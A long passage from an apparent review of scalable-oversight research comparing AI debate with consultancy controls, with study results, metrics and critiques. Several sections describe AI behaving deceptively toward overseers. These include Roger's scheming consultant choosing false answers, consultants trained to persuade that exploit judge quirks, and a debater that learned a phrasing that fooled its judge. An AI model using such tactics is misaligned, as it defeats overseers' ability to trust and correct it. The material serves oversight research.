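The gap between honest and dishonest arguments is the same in every row, yet accuracy falls by 16 points. Wrong consultants also appear to gain more from the extra persuasiveness, because right ones were already close to the maximum. Khan and colleagues observed this larger gain but explained it differently. Models trained with RLHF already argue well for correct answers and badly for incorrect ones, so selecting for persuasiveness has more room to improve the incorrect arguments, possibly by finding deceptive ones. Both explanations predict that accuracy will fall as consultants become more persuasive.

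Several of their other results suggest that deference played a part, at least for model judges. When consultancies ran for more rounds, with a model asking the questions, the judge became less likely to believe both right and wrong consultants, and accuracy rose. They suspected that asking more questions made the judge less inclined to go along with the consultant. Taking a majority vote over repeated judgments improved accuracy by about 4 points in debates but slightly reduced it in consultancies. Voting averages out random errors, so this result would be expected if the consultancy errors mostly came from a consistent bias. With their early prompts, the judge also believed invented quotations as readily as verified ones, which they fixed by rewriting the instructions.

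They also chose the consultant's prompts by win rate. This was a reasonable way to get a strong consultant without using the answer key, but it meant developing the control to maximise agreement, and raising agreement above 50% lowers the control's accuracy ceiling.

The human judges look less gullible. Khan and colleagues attributed 74% of the mistaken verdicts in consultancies to a failure to extract key evidence, and only 14% to judges trusting a wrong consultant without plausible evidence. The judges had usually tried to find evidence for the other answer. But when a consultant produces no contrary evidence, the judge can't tell whether the consultant is hiding it or none exists, and many judges eventually sided with the consultant.

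The trend matters even if deference explains it. If developers reward a model for winning a rater's agreement, training will produce arguments that increase agreement regardless of the truth. The downward slope is a reasonable cause for concern about this, but it is a poor measure of how much an opponent improves the judge's reasoning.

### Is accuracy the wrong measure?

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object to comparing debate with assigned consultancy at all. They argue that a win for debate shows only that hearing both sides every time is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. They consider this worth knowing, but of little use for finding the best of several oversight methods. Letting the consultant choose its answer wouldn't solve the problem, because the result would then depend on how honest today's models are.

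They tried their alternative, the agent score difference, on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models as experts. They reported the results in a form based on squared errors, which simplifies to

ASD = 2 × [*p*(true) − *p*(false)]

These two probabilities play the same role as *a* and *b*, except that they measure the judge's degree of belief instead of yes-or-no verdicts. So if the expert is equally likely to argue for either answer, the judge's average probability for the correct answer is ½ + ASD/4. The results convert as follows.

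| Protocol | Agent score difference | Average probability for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 81% |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 81% |
| Assigned consultancy | 0.28 to 0.37 | 57% to 59% |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 | 84% to 86% |

The judge scored at least 25 points higher with debate than with consultancy, but no more than 5 points higher than with no help. Consultancy therefore left the judge far worse off than no help, which can easily happen when the judge can see the whole problem and would often solve it alone. Under these conditions, a large win over assigned consultancy is almost no evidence that debate is useful.

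Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues attribute consultancy's poor result to the conversation, since the judge did much better after reading one argument without asking questions. The consultant was also consistently persuasive, which fits a judge who agrees with nearly everything. But the prompts also differed. The instructions for asking questions included a warning that the consultant might be dishonest, while the instructions for the final verdict didn't. The study used one small judge model and 100 questions, so it's hard to know how far the finding generalises.

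The conversion also shows that the squared-error version of the new metric contains the same information as the old one. It ranks protocols exactly as the judge's average probability for the correct answer would if the adviser were assigned that answer half the time. The logarithmic version in the main definition behaves differently. It gives 0.25 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 but 1.10 for 0.3 and 0.1, although both pairs differ by 0.2, so a sceptical judge produces a higher score. The squared-error version changes only the interpretation. Consultancy accuracy depends on an arbitrary choice to make the adviser wrong half the time if it is read as an estimate of how much a single adviser helps, but it is a serviceable estimate of whether the adviser does better by being honest, because it rises and falls with *a* − *b*.

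### What the 50% assignment is good for

One good reason to assign the consultant the right and wrong answers equally often is that the judge then faces the same odds as in a debate. If the consultant were right 80% of the time, a judge could score 80% by always accepting its answer, without reading the argument. Debate would then appear to offer no benefit, even if its judges reached 80% by weighing the evidence.

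An even split also produces enough sessions with wrong advice, which matter most for safety. If a consultant is wrong in only 10 of 100 sessions, researchers have only those ten for studying how judges cope with a misleading expert. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the even split gives equal statistical power for right and wrong advice. But they caution that it can't test another realistic danger, in which a judge knows what the model really answered, knows that the model is usually correct, and stops checking.

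With equal odds and equal space, the conditions differ mainly in whether there is an opponent, which is the best argument for the control. But an opponent both argues for the other answer and attacks the first expert's case, and comparing debate with a single consultant measures these two effects together.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Michael and colleagues listed their judges' lack of strong prior views as a limitation. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited judges who did have such views. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half were sceptical. They assessed factual claims about the disease, such as that cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones, before and after three rounds in which GPT-4o played either the debaters or the consultant. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

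With debate, judges' accuracy rose 7 points from their first answers, from 63.2% to 70.1%. With consultancy it slipped from 61.4% to 60.0%, which left debate 10 points ahead. Debate's lead was 15 points for judges with mainstream beliefs and 5 points for sceptics, though the lead for sceptics isn't statistically significant (p = 0.2). The difference between the two groups isn't significant either (p = 0.13), so it's too early to say that debate helps one of them more. The conference abstract of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports an overall advantage of 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

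Rahman and colleagues also report results separately for right and wrong consultants, so we can calculate *a* and *b*. The table shows them alongside the 2023 figures. The 88% for human consultants assumes that they were assigned right and wrong answers equally often.

| Consultant | Accepts right consultant | Accepts wrong consultant | Agreement | Consultancy accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
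| People, hidden story | 88% | 40% | 64% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4, hidden story | 74% | 13% | 44% | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4o, COVID-19 claims | 84% | 63% | 73% | 60% | 70% |

With GPT-4, judges disagreed more often than they agreed, and debate had no advantage. The COVID-19 judges were the most trusting, and they gave up a correct first answer about half the time when a wrong consultant challenged it.

The threshold model used above gives a rough estimate of how much this trust mattered. If the COVID-19 judges had distinguished right consultants from wrong ones just as well but used a neutral threshold, their accuracy would have been about 63% instead of 60%. With the human consultants of 2023, accuracy would have been about 76% instead of 74%. By this estimate, trust explains 2 or 3 points of debate's 10-point advantage in each study. Most of the rest reflects how hard it was for people to recognise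 a wrong consultant when nobody argued the other side.

Model judges may be more deferential. Rahman and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, judge the COVID-19 claims. It scored 71% with debate, 19 points more than with consultancy. Its consultancy score of about 52% is close to what a judge would get by agreeing with the consultant every time.

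## The single adviser who chooses the answer

In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to argue for. This removes the most artificial feature of assigned consultancy, which is that the experimenter makes the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. Fabien Roger proposed open consultancy in March 2024 and urged researchers to check that debate improves on it. Some have since adopted it, including Recchia and colleagues, who compared open consultancy alone with open consultancy plus an added intervention. Others have kept assigned consultancy, as Carro and colleagues did in October 2026 when they told their consultant which statement to defend.

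### Roger's argument

Roger considered an AI that has more knowledge than its overseers and may be scheming, meaning that it behaves well to hide aims of its own. His argument for letting such a model pick the answer depends on how developers train it. They reward the model according to how convincing the judge finds its case, so it learns to pick the answer it can defend best. If true answers are easier to defend, even a scheming model gets more reward by picking the true one.

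Let *c*(true) be how convincing the best case for the true answer is, and *c*(false) the same for the false answer. A trained consultant who knows both values picks the true answer exactly when *c*(true) is larger. Assigned consultancy does better than chance only when the same condition holds, so Roger concluded that open consultancy is about as safe as assigned consultancy against a scheming model.

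Open consultancy also makes better use of a noisy judge. Suppose that on every question a judge accepts a true case 60% of the time and a false one 40% of the time. With assigned answers, the judge is right 60% of the time. But a consultant is always more likely to convince this judge by defending the true answer, so a trained consultant would choose correctly every time. In Roger's version, developers need the judge only during training, and afterwards they take the consultant's choice as the final answer.

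However, the condition has to hold for each question. If the false case is more convincing on 30% of questions, a trained consultant will pick the false answer on every one of those questions. If the two cases are equally convincing, a scheming consultant can pick the false answer without being any less convincing, whereas assigned consultancy would still be right half the time. Roger replied that anyone who knows the judge can't tell the difference should toss a coin instead of consulting an AI.

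Roger thought open consultancy could beat debate on some questions, such as those that require a long calculation with an unpredictable result. A debater with an assigned answer has little reason to begin the calculation, since the result may favour the opponent. An open consultant can finish the calculation and then choose an answer. Roger gave a 70% probability that open consultancy, with a consultant trained by reinforcement learning, would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on QuALITY. Roger also noted that open consultancy resembles ordinary RLHF, where the model chooses its own answer. This makes it a more realistic control than assigned consultancy.

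### Khan's objections

Akbir Khan, first author of the 2024 study of persuasive debaters, objected that how convincing an argument is depends on the setting in which the judge hears it. A non-expert might accept a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational, and on another occasion an equally plausible argument that it is irrational. In a debate the judge must choose between the two, and much of that judgment comes from comparing them. A judge who hears only one adviser does not make this comparison, so Khan saw no reason to assume that the true case would be more convincing. Where the false case is more convincing, assigned consultancy is safer, because a scheming open consultant would argue for the false answer on every such question.

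Khan still considered open consultancy the better baseline for AI control, which studies how to get useful work safely from models that may be trying to subvert their overseers. In scalable oversight, the main problem is the judge's lack of expertise. Roger accepted that the original post may have overstated the advantage over assigned consultancy. Roger also accepted that debate would probably work better for very capable AIs, because the interaction between arguments matters, but maintained that only experiments could show when this interaction becomes important.

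A researcher who had used the 50% assignment in earlier experiments argued that open consultancy should be compared with open debate, in which one debater chooses an answer and the other opposes it. A debater trained to win would also learn to choose its answer. The 50% assignment was a tool for measurement, not a practical way of getting answers.

Roger agreed that assigned consultancy makes sense as a "debugging baseline" for researchers trying to find out why a debate protocol works or fails. Those looking for the best way to use an untrusted expert should compare debate with its strongest alternative.

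### Open roles from existing transcripts

Kenton and colleagues included both open formats in their 2024 study but did not run new conversations for them. For open consultancy, they kept whichever of the two existing consultancies for each question had Gemini Pro 1.5 defending the answer it gave when asked directly (with access to the article, if there was one). For open debate, they reused the existing debates and called the debater who defended Gemini's own answer the protagonist.

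This method took little effort, but it limits what the results mean. Relabelling a debate doesn't change the verdict, so the average accuracy of open debate is practically the same as that of ordinary debate. The judges in open consultancy also weren't told that the consultant was defending its own answer. That answer was the one Gemini gave when asked directly, not the one it predicted the judge would find most convincing. The experiment therefore tests an adviser that argues for its own answer, not the trained consultant Roger had in mind.

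Gemini's answer was correct on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of text-only questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of questions with images. Judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate on questions with a hidden text, and about equally accurate in both formats on the other two types of task. Debate had consistently led assigned consultancy across all the tasks, but its lead in average accuracy disappeared once the adviser argued for its own answer.

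Kenton and colleagues found that judges were about equally convinced by an open consultant whether it was right or wrong. Compared with open consultancy, judges in open debate did slightly worse when the protagonist was right and much better when it was wrong. Kenton and colleagues concluded that training with open consultancy is more likely than training with open debate to reinforce a model's existing mistakes.

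Roger was not surprised, and in a discussion with Kenton and colleagues described open consultancy as a way to extract what a model believes rather than to catch its mistakes. Roger most wanted to see an experiment that trains a consultant to be as convincing as possible and tests whether it starts arguing for answers it thinks are wrong because they are easier to defend. The control in the 2026 mathematics study by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues comes fairly close, since the model chose its own answers. Its accuracy declined as training continued, which supports Khan's worry but doesn't show whether the model knew its solutions were wrong.

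### Accepting the expert's answer

Anyone who had accepted all of Gemini's answers without reading an argument would have scored 88%, 84% and 71% on the three types of task. This accept-the-expert control takes almost no effort, so a protocol that requires more work from a judge should have some advantage over it. In the corrected results, weaker judges in open consultancy scored roughly the same as the consultant alone, so their work added little or nothing to average accuracy, and debate did no better.

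The control also helped to expose an error. Roger pointed out that weaker judges in the first version of the study would have scored higher by just trusting the consultant. This prompted Kenton and colleagues to check their code, and they found that they had accidentally selected the consultancies using the weak judge's own answers instead of Gemini's.

Beating this control is hard when the expert is usually right. If the expert is right on a share *q* of questions, and *a* and *b* are again the rates at which the judge accepts right and wrong experts, then:

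accuracy = *qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*)

A judge who accepts every answer has *a* and *b* both equal to 1 and an accuracy of *q*. A judge does better only by rejecting more wrong answers than right ones. If the expert is right 88% of the time, right answers outnumber wrong ones by more than seven to one, so the judge must be over seven times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. If the expert is right 71% of the time, the required ratio is about 2.4. A judge who is equally convinced by right and wrong experts can never beat the control if the expert is right more than half the time.

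A hypothetical example shows why average accuracy and accuracy on the expert's mistakes can rank protocols differently.

| Protocol | Accepts right expert | Accepts wrong expert | Accuracy if expert is right 88% of the time | Accuracy if expert is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the expert | 100% | 100% | 88% | 50% |
| Open consultancy | 95% | 80% | 86% | 58% |
| Open debate | 88% | 50% | 83% | 69% |

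In this example, debate catches half of the expert's mistakes and consultancy catches a fifth. But when the expert is right 88% of the time, there are few mistakes to catch, and debate loses more by rejecting right answers than it gains by rejecting wrong ones. Debate has a higher average accuracy than consultancy only if the expert is right less than about 81% of the time.

The average is the sensible measure for someone who just wants answers from a mostly reliable model. The model's mistakes matter more for oversight, because a judge who accepts them will reward them in training. Kenton and colleagues suggest that noticing these mistakes is perhaps the most important thing a weak judge can do. But a judge could catch every mistake by rejecting everything, so researchers need to report how often the judge accepts correct answers as well as how often it accepts incorrect ones.

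### Mistaken advisers and very hard questions

The judge's acceptance rates would probably change if the experimenter assigned the answer, although the last column of the hypothetical example assumes they stay the same. An assigned consultant often has to defend an answer it doesn't believe, whereas an open consultant that gives a wrong answer usually believes it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) had models choose a position in each of 145 scenarios and then repeated the experiment with the positions switched. The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Assigned consultancy may therefore make wrong advice look easier to catch than it is.

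Simulations in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) give weak evidence of this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, and a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, challenged its reasoning and decided whether to accept each answer. When Sonnet was honestly mistaken, Haiku accepted 7 of its 47 wrong answers unchanged (15%). When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer on every question, Haiku accepted 6% or 9%, depending on the instructions. The numbers are small, and the questions Sonnet gets wrong are presumably harder for Haiku too, though a real overseer would face the same difficulty.

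The simulations also show that beating the accept-the-expert control isn't always a good sign. The table counts a verdict as correct if Haiku accepted a right first answer unchanged, or did not accept a wrong one unchanged. The table includes 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an even harder test.

| | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 76% | 19% |
| Reject every answer | 24% | 81% |
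| Haiku's verdicts | 71% | 60% |
| Right answers accepted | 67% | 25% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 15% | 32% |

On GPQA Diamond, Haiku scored lower than the accept-the-expert control, even though it could tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well. About 94% of the answers it accepted were right. On Humanity's Last Exam, it beat the same control by 41 points but accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. It scored higher only because most of the expert's answers were wrong and it rejected most answers. When the expert is usually wrong, a control that rejects every answer is harder to beat than one that accepts every answer.

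### A critic who may agree

In their May 2026 study, Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy as their main control. The proposer, the expert who writes the solution, defends it in two speeches. In debate, the critic also chooses whether to agree with the proposer. The weaker, answer-only control has no speeches. Every condition uses the same solutions, so differences between conditions come from what else the judge reads.

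Three of the five model pairs worked on 976 competitive programming problems, and the other two worked on 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. In each pair, the stronger model was both proposer and critic, and the weaker model was the judge.

To calculate macro-F1, one first computes an F1 score for the verdict "correct":

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "correct" and one for the verdict "incorrect". For the first score, hits are right solutions that the judge marks correct, false alarms are wrong solutions marked correct, and misses are right solutions marked incorrect. The second score is calculated the same way for "incorrect". Accepting every solution scores zero on the second, so the accept-the-expert control does badly on macro-F1 however good the expert is.

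| Expert and judge | Task | Debate minus open consultancy | One critique minus answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | +2.3 |

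The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant, and those in the last two are not. The puzzle results are imprecise because there were only 120 puzzles. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the Gemini pair's gain over consultancy is 6 to 23 points. The two nonsignificant results rule out only gains larger than about 3 to 5 points.

Macro-F1 can make an improvement look larger than plain accuracy does, because wrong solutions count for half of the score even when they are a minority. For the first Qwen pair, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 87.9%, a gain about half as large as the one in macro-F1. Accuracy also allows a comparison with simply accepting the proposer's solution or the critic's verdict.

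| Expert | Accept the proposer | Open consultancy | Debate | Accept the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 73.7% | 80.5% | 87.9% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 80.8% | 91.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.5% | 69.7% | 80.7% | 78.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 67.7% | 81.9% | 83.1% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | 76.4% | 77.6% | 76.4% |

Judges beat the accept-the-expert control in every row, unlike in the 2024 study. These experts were wrong more often, which left judges more mistakes to catch. Debate helped judges catch the expert's mistakes without making them reject more right answers. In the three successful pairs, judges accepted 49% to 70% of wrong solutions after consultancy and 22% to 47% after debate. They accepted at least 95% of right solutions in both conditions.

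The difference may arise because the critic was free to agree. In the 2024 debates, the second debater had to attack the protagonist's answer even when it was right. Kenton and colleagues had suggested that letting both debaters defend the same answer might improve accuracy.

The last column makes the debate results less impressive, however. In the successful pairs, a developer who skipped the judge and took the critic's verdict would have done about as well. The usual reason for keeping a weaker judge is that the stronger model may not be trustworthy, but these critics had no incentive to mislead anyone. The results therefore show that some weak judges can make good use of a mostly honest critic, but they provide little evidence about whether those judges could resist a dishonest one.

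Judges in the unsuccessful pairs failed to check critiques. In one programming problem, for example, the proposer's code gave the wrong output when the input was zero, and the critic pointed this out. The gpt-oss judge replied that the code treated zero as a special case, which it did not, and approved the solution with 99% confidence.

Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the critic's first message. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the solution and this message reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Later rebuttals made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues suggest a shorter procedure with one answer, one critique and one verdict, but caution that rebuttals might still be useful in training.

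### A better prompt for the control

The judge's instructions had a large effect on the size of the gain. In the original prompt for the programming problems, the judge had to treat the proposer's defence as biased and work through an example independently. Elasky and colleagues noticed that judges sometimes invented a bug and overruled a proposer and critic who were both right. They removed these instructions and two related ones, then reran the judgments for the first Qwen pair. They also tried the 122B model, which had played the experts, as the judge.

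| Judge and prompt | Answer only | Open consultancy | Debate | Debate's gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| 35B, simpler | 74.6 | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| 122B, original | 80.1 | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| 122B, simpler | 78.8 | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 (p = 0.12) |

The gain fell from 14.0 points to 1.9 because the control score improved while the debate score barely changed. With the original judge, the simpler prompt alone halved the gain. Elasky and colleagues consider 7.3 points the more reliable estimate for this pair. It is the low end of the 7-to-16-point range they report for the three successful pairs.

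The two rows with the larger judge call for more caution, because a judge as capable as the experts is no longer a weak supervisor. They do show how much of debate's benefit depends on the judge being weaker than the critic. With the larger judge, one critique still improved on the answer-only control by about 5 points, so the choice between the two controls matters here too.

The simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in every condition, partly because that judge more often returned verdicts in an unreadable format, and debate still brought no gain. The researchers didn't try the simpler prompt on the puzzles, so we don't know whether it would reduce the gains of 14.0 and 15.7 points there, as it halved the first Qwen pair's gain.

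### What the second consultant changed

Debate uses more computation than consultancy, which could explain some of its benefit. Elasky and colleagues therefore tried two consultants, each of which solved the problem and defended its own solution without seeing the other's work. The judge gave a verdict on each solution. In the main text, they write that adding the second consultant doesn't close the gap to debate, and they give differences of +0.021 (p = 0.24) and −0.056 (p = 0.003) for the two Qwen pairs. A reader could easily take these differences for the gap remaining between debate and two consultants.

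Their appendix shows that the figures are the scores for two consultants minus the scores for one. For the first Qwen pair, a second consultant raised macro-F1 from 69.5 to 71.7 (95% confidence interval for the change, −1.5 to +5.6 points). Debate scored 83.3 with the same judge and the original prompt, so it still led by about 12 points. Nobody has repeated the test with the simpler prompt, where debate's lead over one consultant was only 7.3 points.

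For the second Qwen pair, the extra consultant lowered the score from 69.4 to 63.8. This doesn't help explain debate's advantage, because debate had no advantage over a single consultant for that pair. The test therefore supports the claim about computation for only one pair of models, and only for the way the researchers used the computation.

The token counts for the single critique give stronger evidence. Excluding the proposer's original solution, which every condition shared, the single-critique condition used about 31,000 tokens (units of text) per problem for the first Qwen pair, compared with 38,000 for open consultancy. It also used fewer tokens than consultancy in the Gemini and Opus pairs. In all three pairs, judges who read one critique were 8 to 10 points more accurate than judges who read the proposer's full defence. Extra computation can't explain that difference, because the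 critique condition used less.

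## Two independent cases without rebuttal

Debate's lead over a single consultant comes both from the judge hearing a case for each answer and from rebuttal. In September 2024, Arnesen, Rein and Michael separated these effects by comparing debate with three versions of consultancy, two of which they introduced.

### Three kinds of consultancy

They used HARD questions from QuALITY, with two answers each, and hid the story from the judge. The experts were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, and the judge was a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo. In a debate, each expert wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both openings.

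Single consultancy is assigned consultancy without questions from the judge. One model writes two speeches for its assigned answer.

Ensembled consultancy runs two single consultancies on the same question, one for each answer, and averages the judge's verdicts. With *p*(true) and *p*(false) again standing for how far the judge believes each answer after hearing only the case for it:

averaged probability of the true answer = ½ + [*p*(true) − *p*(false)] / 2

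The averaged verdict is correct whenever *p*(true) is larger than *p*(false), even if the judge believes both consultants. For example, a judge who is 90% convinced by the right consultant and 70% convinced by the wrong one judges one of the two consultancies incorrectly. But the average gives the true answer a probability of 60%, so the averaged verdict is correct.

In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches in one transcript and gives a single verdict. The transcript has four speeches, as in a debate, but neither consultant sees the other's.

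| Format | Judge accuracy | Gain over the row above | What the format adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | | |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 4 points | A case for each answer |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 3 points | Both cases in one context |
| Debate | 77% | 2 points | Replies, and experts trained against an opponent |

These figures are averages over all stages of the experts' training, on 433 questions. Debate led single consultancy by 9 points but double consultancy by only 2, so about three-quarters of the 9-point gain did not require any exchange between the experts.

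The gain in accuracy from single to ensembled consultancy may come more from extra evidence than from removing bias. A lone consultant wrote only half as much as the two debaters together, whereas Michael and colleagues had doubled their lone consultant's limits. In the threshold model used earlier, an unbiased judge who is right about 68% of the time after reading one case would be right about 75% of the time after comparing two independent ones. The observed accuracy was only 72%, so the second case could account for the whole gain. Correcting the judge's general trust or distrust could have added only about a percentage point, because this judge sided with the consultants between 36% and about 50% of the time.

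The gain from reading both cases together is harder to attribute to the amount of evidence, since ensembled consultancy uses the same speeches. A judge who sees the speeches together can notice, for instance, that one side's quotation answers the question while the other's is only compatible with that side's answer.

Arnesen and colleagues also divided the questions by difficulty. They counted a question as easy if the debate model, before its final stage of training, chose to defend the correct answer, which it did 66% of the time, and as hard otherwise. On easy questions, debate and double consultancy were nearly equal, at 82.5% and 82.2%. On hard ones, debate led 65.7% to 62.0%. Weighting the two groups by size gives debate an overall lead of about 1.5 points, almost all of it from the roughly 150 hard questions.

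### Rebuttal or training

Debaters can reply to each other, unlike the consultants in double consultancy, and they are also different models. Arnesen and colleagues trained the debaters to win debates and the consultants to win single consultancies. They then used the same consultants in the ensembled and double versions, so the consultants had not been trained for double consultancy.

To separate the effect of replies from the effect of training, they trained new models to give only one speech each. Nobody can reply in a one-turn debate, so the judge sees the same format as in double consultancy, and the main remaining difference is how the experts were trained. At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate with the debate model and the consultant. From the halfway point on, the judge was more accurate with every version of the debate model than with any version of the consultant.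 The difference was statistically significant for all but the final version of the consultant.

The judge was also about as accurate after one-turn debates as after two-turn debates. Khan et al. and Kenton et al. had found no benefit from additional rounds either. This suggests that most of the last 2 points came from training against an opponent and little from rebuttal. But the exception for the final consultant is awkward, because a developer would normally use the final version of a model.

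A one-turn debate can also be described as double consultancy with expert models trained for that format. Under that description, two independent cases matched a full debate once the experts had been trained for the format. The judge needed competing cases but not an exchange between the experts.

Better debaters might change this, since an 8-billion-parameter model may be bad at rebuttal. Arnesen and colleagues found apparent refutations in the transcripts but little sign that they affected the verdicts, and they couldn't tell whether the debaters refuted poorly or the judge ignored good refutations. In the May 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, one critique provided nearly all of debate's benefit, but that critique responded to a particular solution, which an independent case cannot do.

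### Why the judge needed retraining

An untrained GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, even before the consultants were trained to persuade it. As shown earlier, this much agreement limits accuracy in single consultancy to 78%. Khan and colleagues' judge agreed with their strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Arnesen and colleagues wanted a tougher control, so they trained the judge to treat a consultant as equally likely to be right or wrong.

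They also needed reliable probabilities, because the judge's confidence would serve as the experts' reward, and the untrained judge was overconfident. They fine-tuned it on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from the two earlier studies with human judges, using those judges' verdicts and confidence levels as labels. About 10% of the human judges had picked the wrong answer. The retrained judge was more accurate and better calibrated on both formats. With the untrained judge, debate's lead over single consultancy would probably have been larger than 9 points.

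### What training against an opponent changed

The strongest reply in favor of debate is that the judge was 4 points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the same model before self-play training (p < 10⁻⁶). Training the consultants did not detectably improve the judge's accuracy in any of the three versions of consultancy, including the one in which the judge read both cases together.

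In training, the model wrote two versions of a speech for the same side of a question. Each version was scored on the judge's final confidence in that side, without reference to the correct answer, and training then made the higher-scoring version more likely. Both kinds of expert became more persuasive. The debaters' estimated win rate against other versions of themselves rose from 31% to 67%, and the share of verdicts in the consultants' favour rose from 36% to about 50%.

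The debaters and consultants became persuasive in different ways. By the end of training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. The consultants quoted 70% less, although this change was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches repeated the first. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that debaters have more reason to quote because unsupported claims look weaker beside a well-evidenced case. Extra quotations also show the judge more of the hidden story, so it is unclear whether the same training would help a judge who can already read all of it.

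The debaters' skills also carried over better than the consultants' to a judge they had not trained against. The debaters' win rates under an untrained GPT-4o judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates under the original judge. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had learned to exploit quirks of the original judge.

The evidence that consultancy training doesn't help is weaker than the evidence that debate training does. In the one-turn experiments, the judge's accuracy tended to rise with the skill of single and ensembled consultants, but the trend was too noisy to be significant. Still, if the 4-point gain from training continues with stronger models, it matters more than the 2-point lead between formats, since debate is meant to be a training method.

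### An earlier experiment with separate cases

Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* had already used two cases without rebuttal, but as the method being tested, not as the control. Because Anthropic's earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents over several rounds, Radhakrishnan had versions of Claude 2 write one argument for each answer to a QuALITY question, without seeing the opposing argument. The judge read both arguments but not the story.

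The only control was a judge without arguments, which Radhakrishnan calls the "blind" judge. Radhakrishnan trained the debaters by reinforcement learning and, in parallel, trained the judge on the correct answers. It also trained the blind judge on the same questions. On 500 new questions, the accuracy of the judge with arguments rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while the blind judge's accuracy stayed at 66% to 67%.

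The lead over the blind judge therefore grew from about 6 points to 11. The blind judge didn't improve, so practice on the questions alone wasn't enough, but the results don't show that better debaters caused the growth. The scores are broken down by stage of the judge's training, not by debater strength, and Radhakrishnan found no strong relationship between debater skill and judge accuracy. Without a consultancy condition, the experiment also can't show whether one argument would have helped as much as two.

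An opponent didn't always stop the debater from exploiting the judge, either. In early runs with a fixed judge, the debater learned to open its case for a wrong answer by conceding that the other answer might seem right at first. This phrasing made the judge more likely to side with the debater, whether or not its answer was true. Radhakrishnan reports that training the judge in parallel solved the problem. The benefit that Arnesen and colleagues found may therefore depend partly on a judge that is hard to fool.

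### Independent advice on difficult science questions

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, presented at a machine learning conference in July 2026, tested double consultancy without hiding a text from the judge. Jiang, Chen and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate-level subjects. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, as consultants, and kept 620 cases in which the paired consultants disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges were two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

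In debate, the experts defended their original answers for five rounds. In double consultancy, each expert wrote five rounds of argument independently. In the new method, disagreement resolution, they listed their points of conflict, decided who had the better argument on each, and could adopt the other's answer. The exchange ended when they agreed or after five rounds. The judge then gave a verdict.

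| Condition | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger consultant's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Debate's lead of about 30 points over the judge alone is misleading, because a judge working alone has to choose from all the options, while the experts narrow the choice to two answers, one of which is always right. Tossing a coin between those two would score 50%, slightly more than the judge scored after a debate.

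Double consultancy beat debate by 8 points on average. Debate won in only 4 of the 12 combinations of questions, consultants and judge, and never by more than 3 points. Disagreement resolution beat double consultancy in 9 of the 12, with an average lead of 5 points. On average, it led by 13 points when the consultants were GLM and Kimi, but trailed by 3 points when they were GPT-4o and Claude. Jiang and colleagues write that interactive protocols "generally outperform" double consultancy, but their results support this only for disagreement resolution, and mainly with GLM and Kimi.

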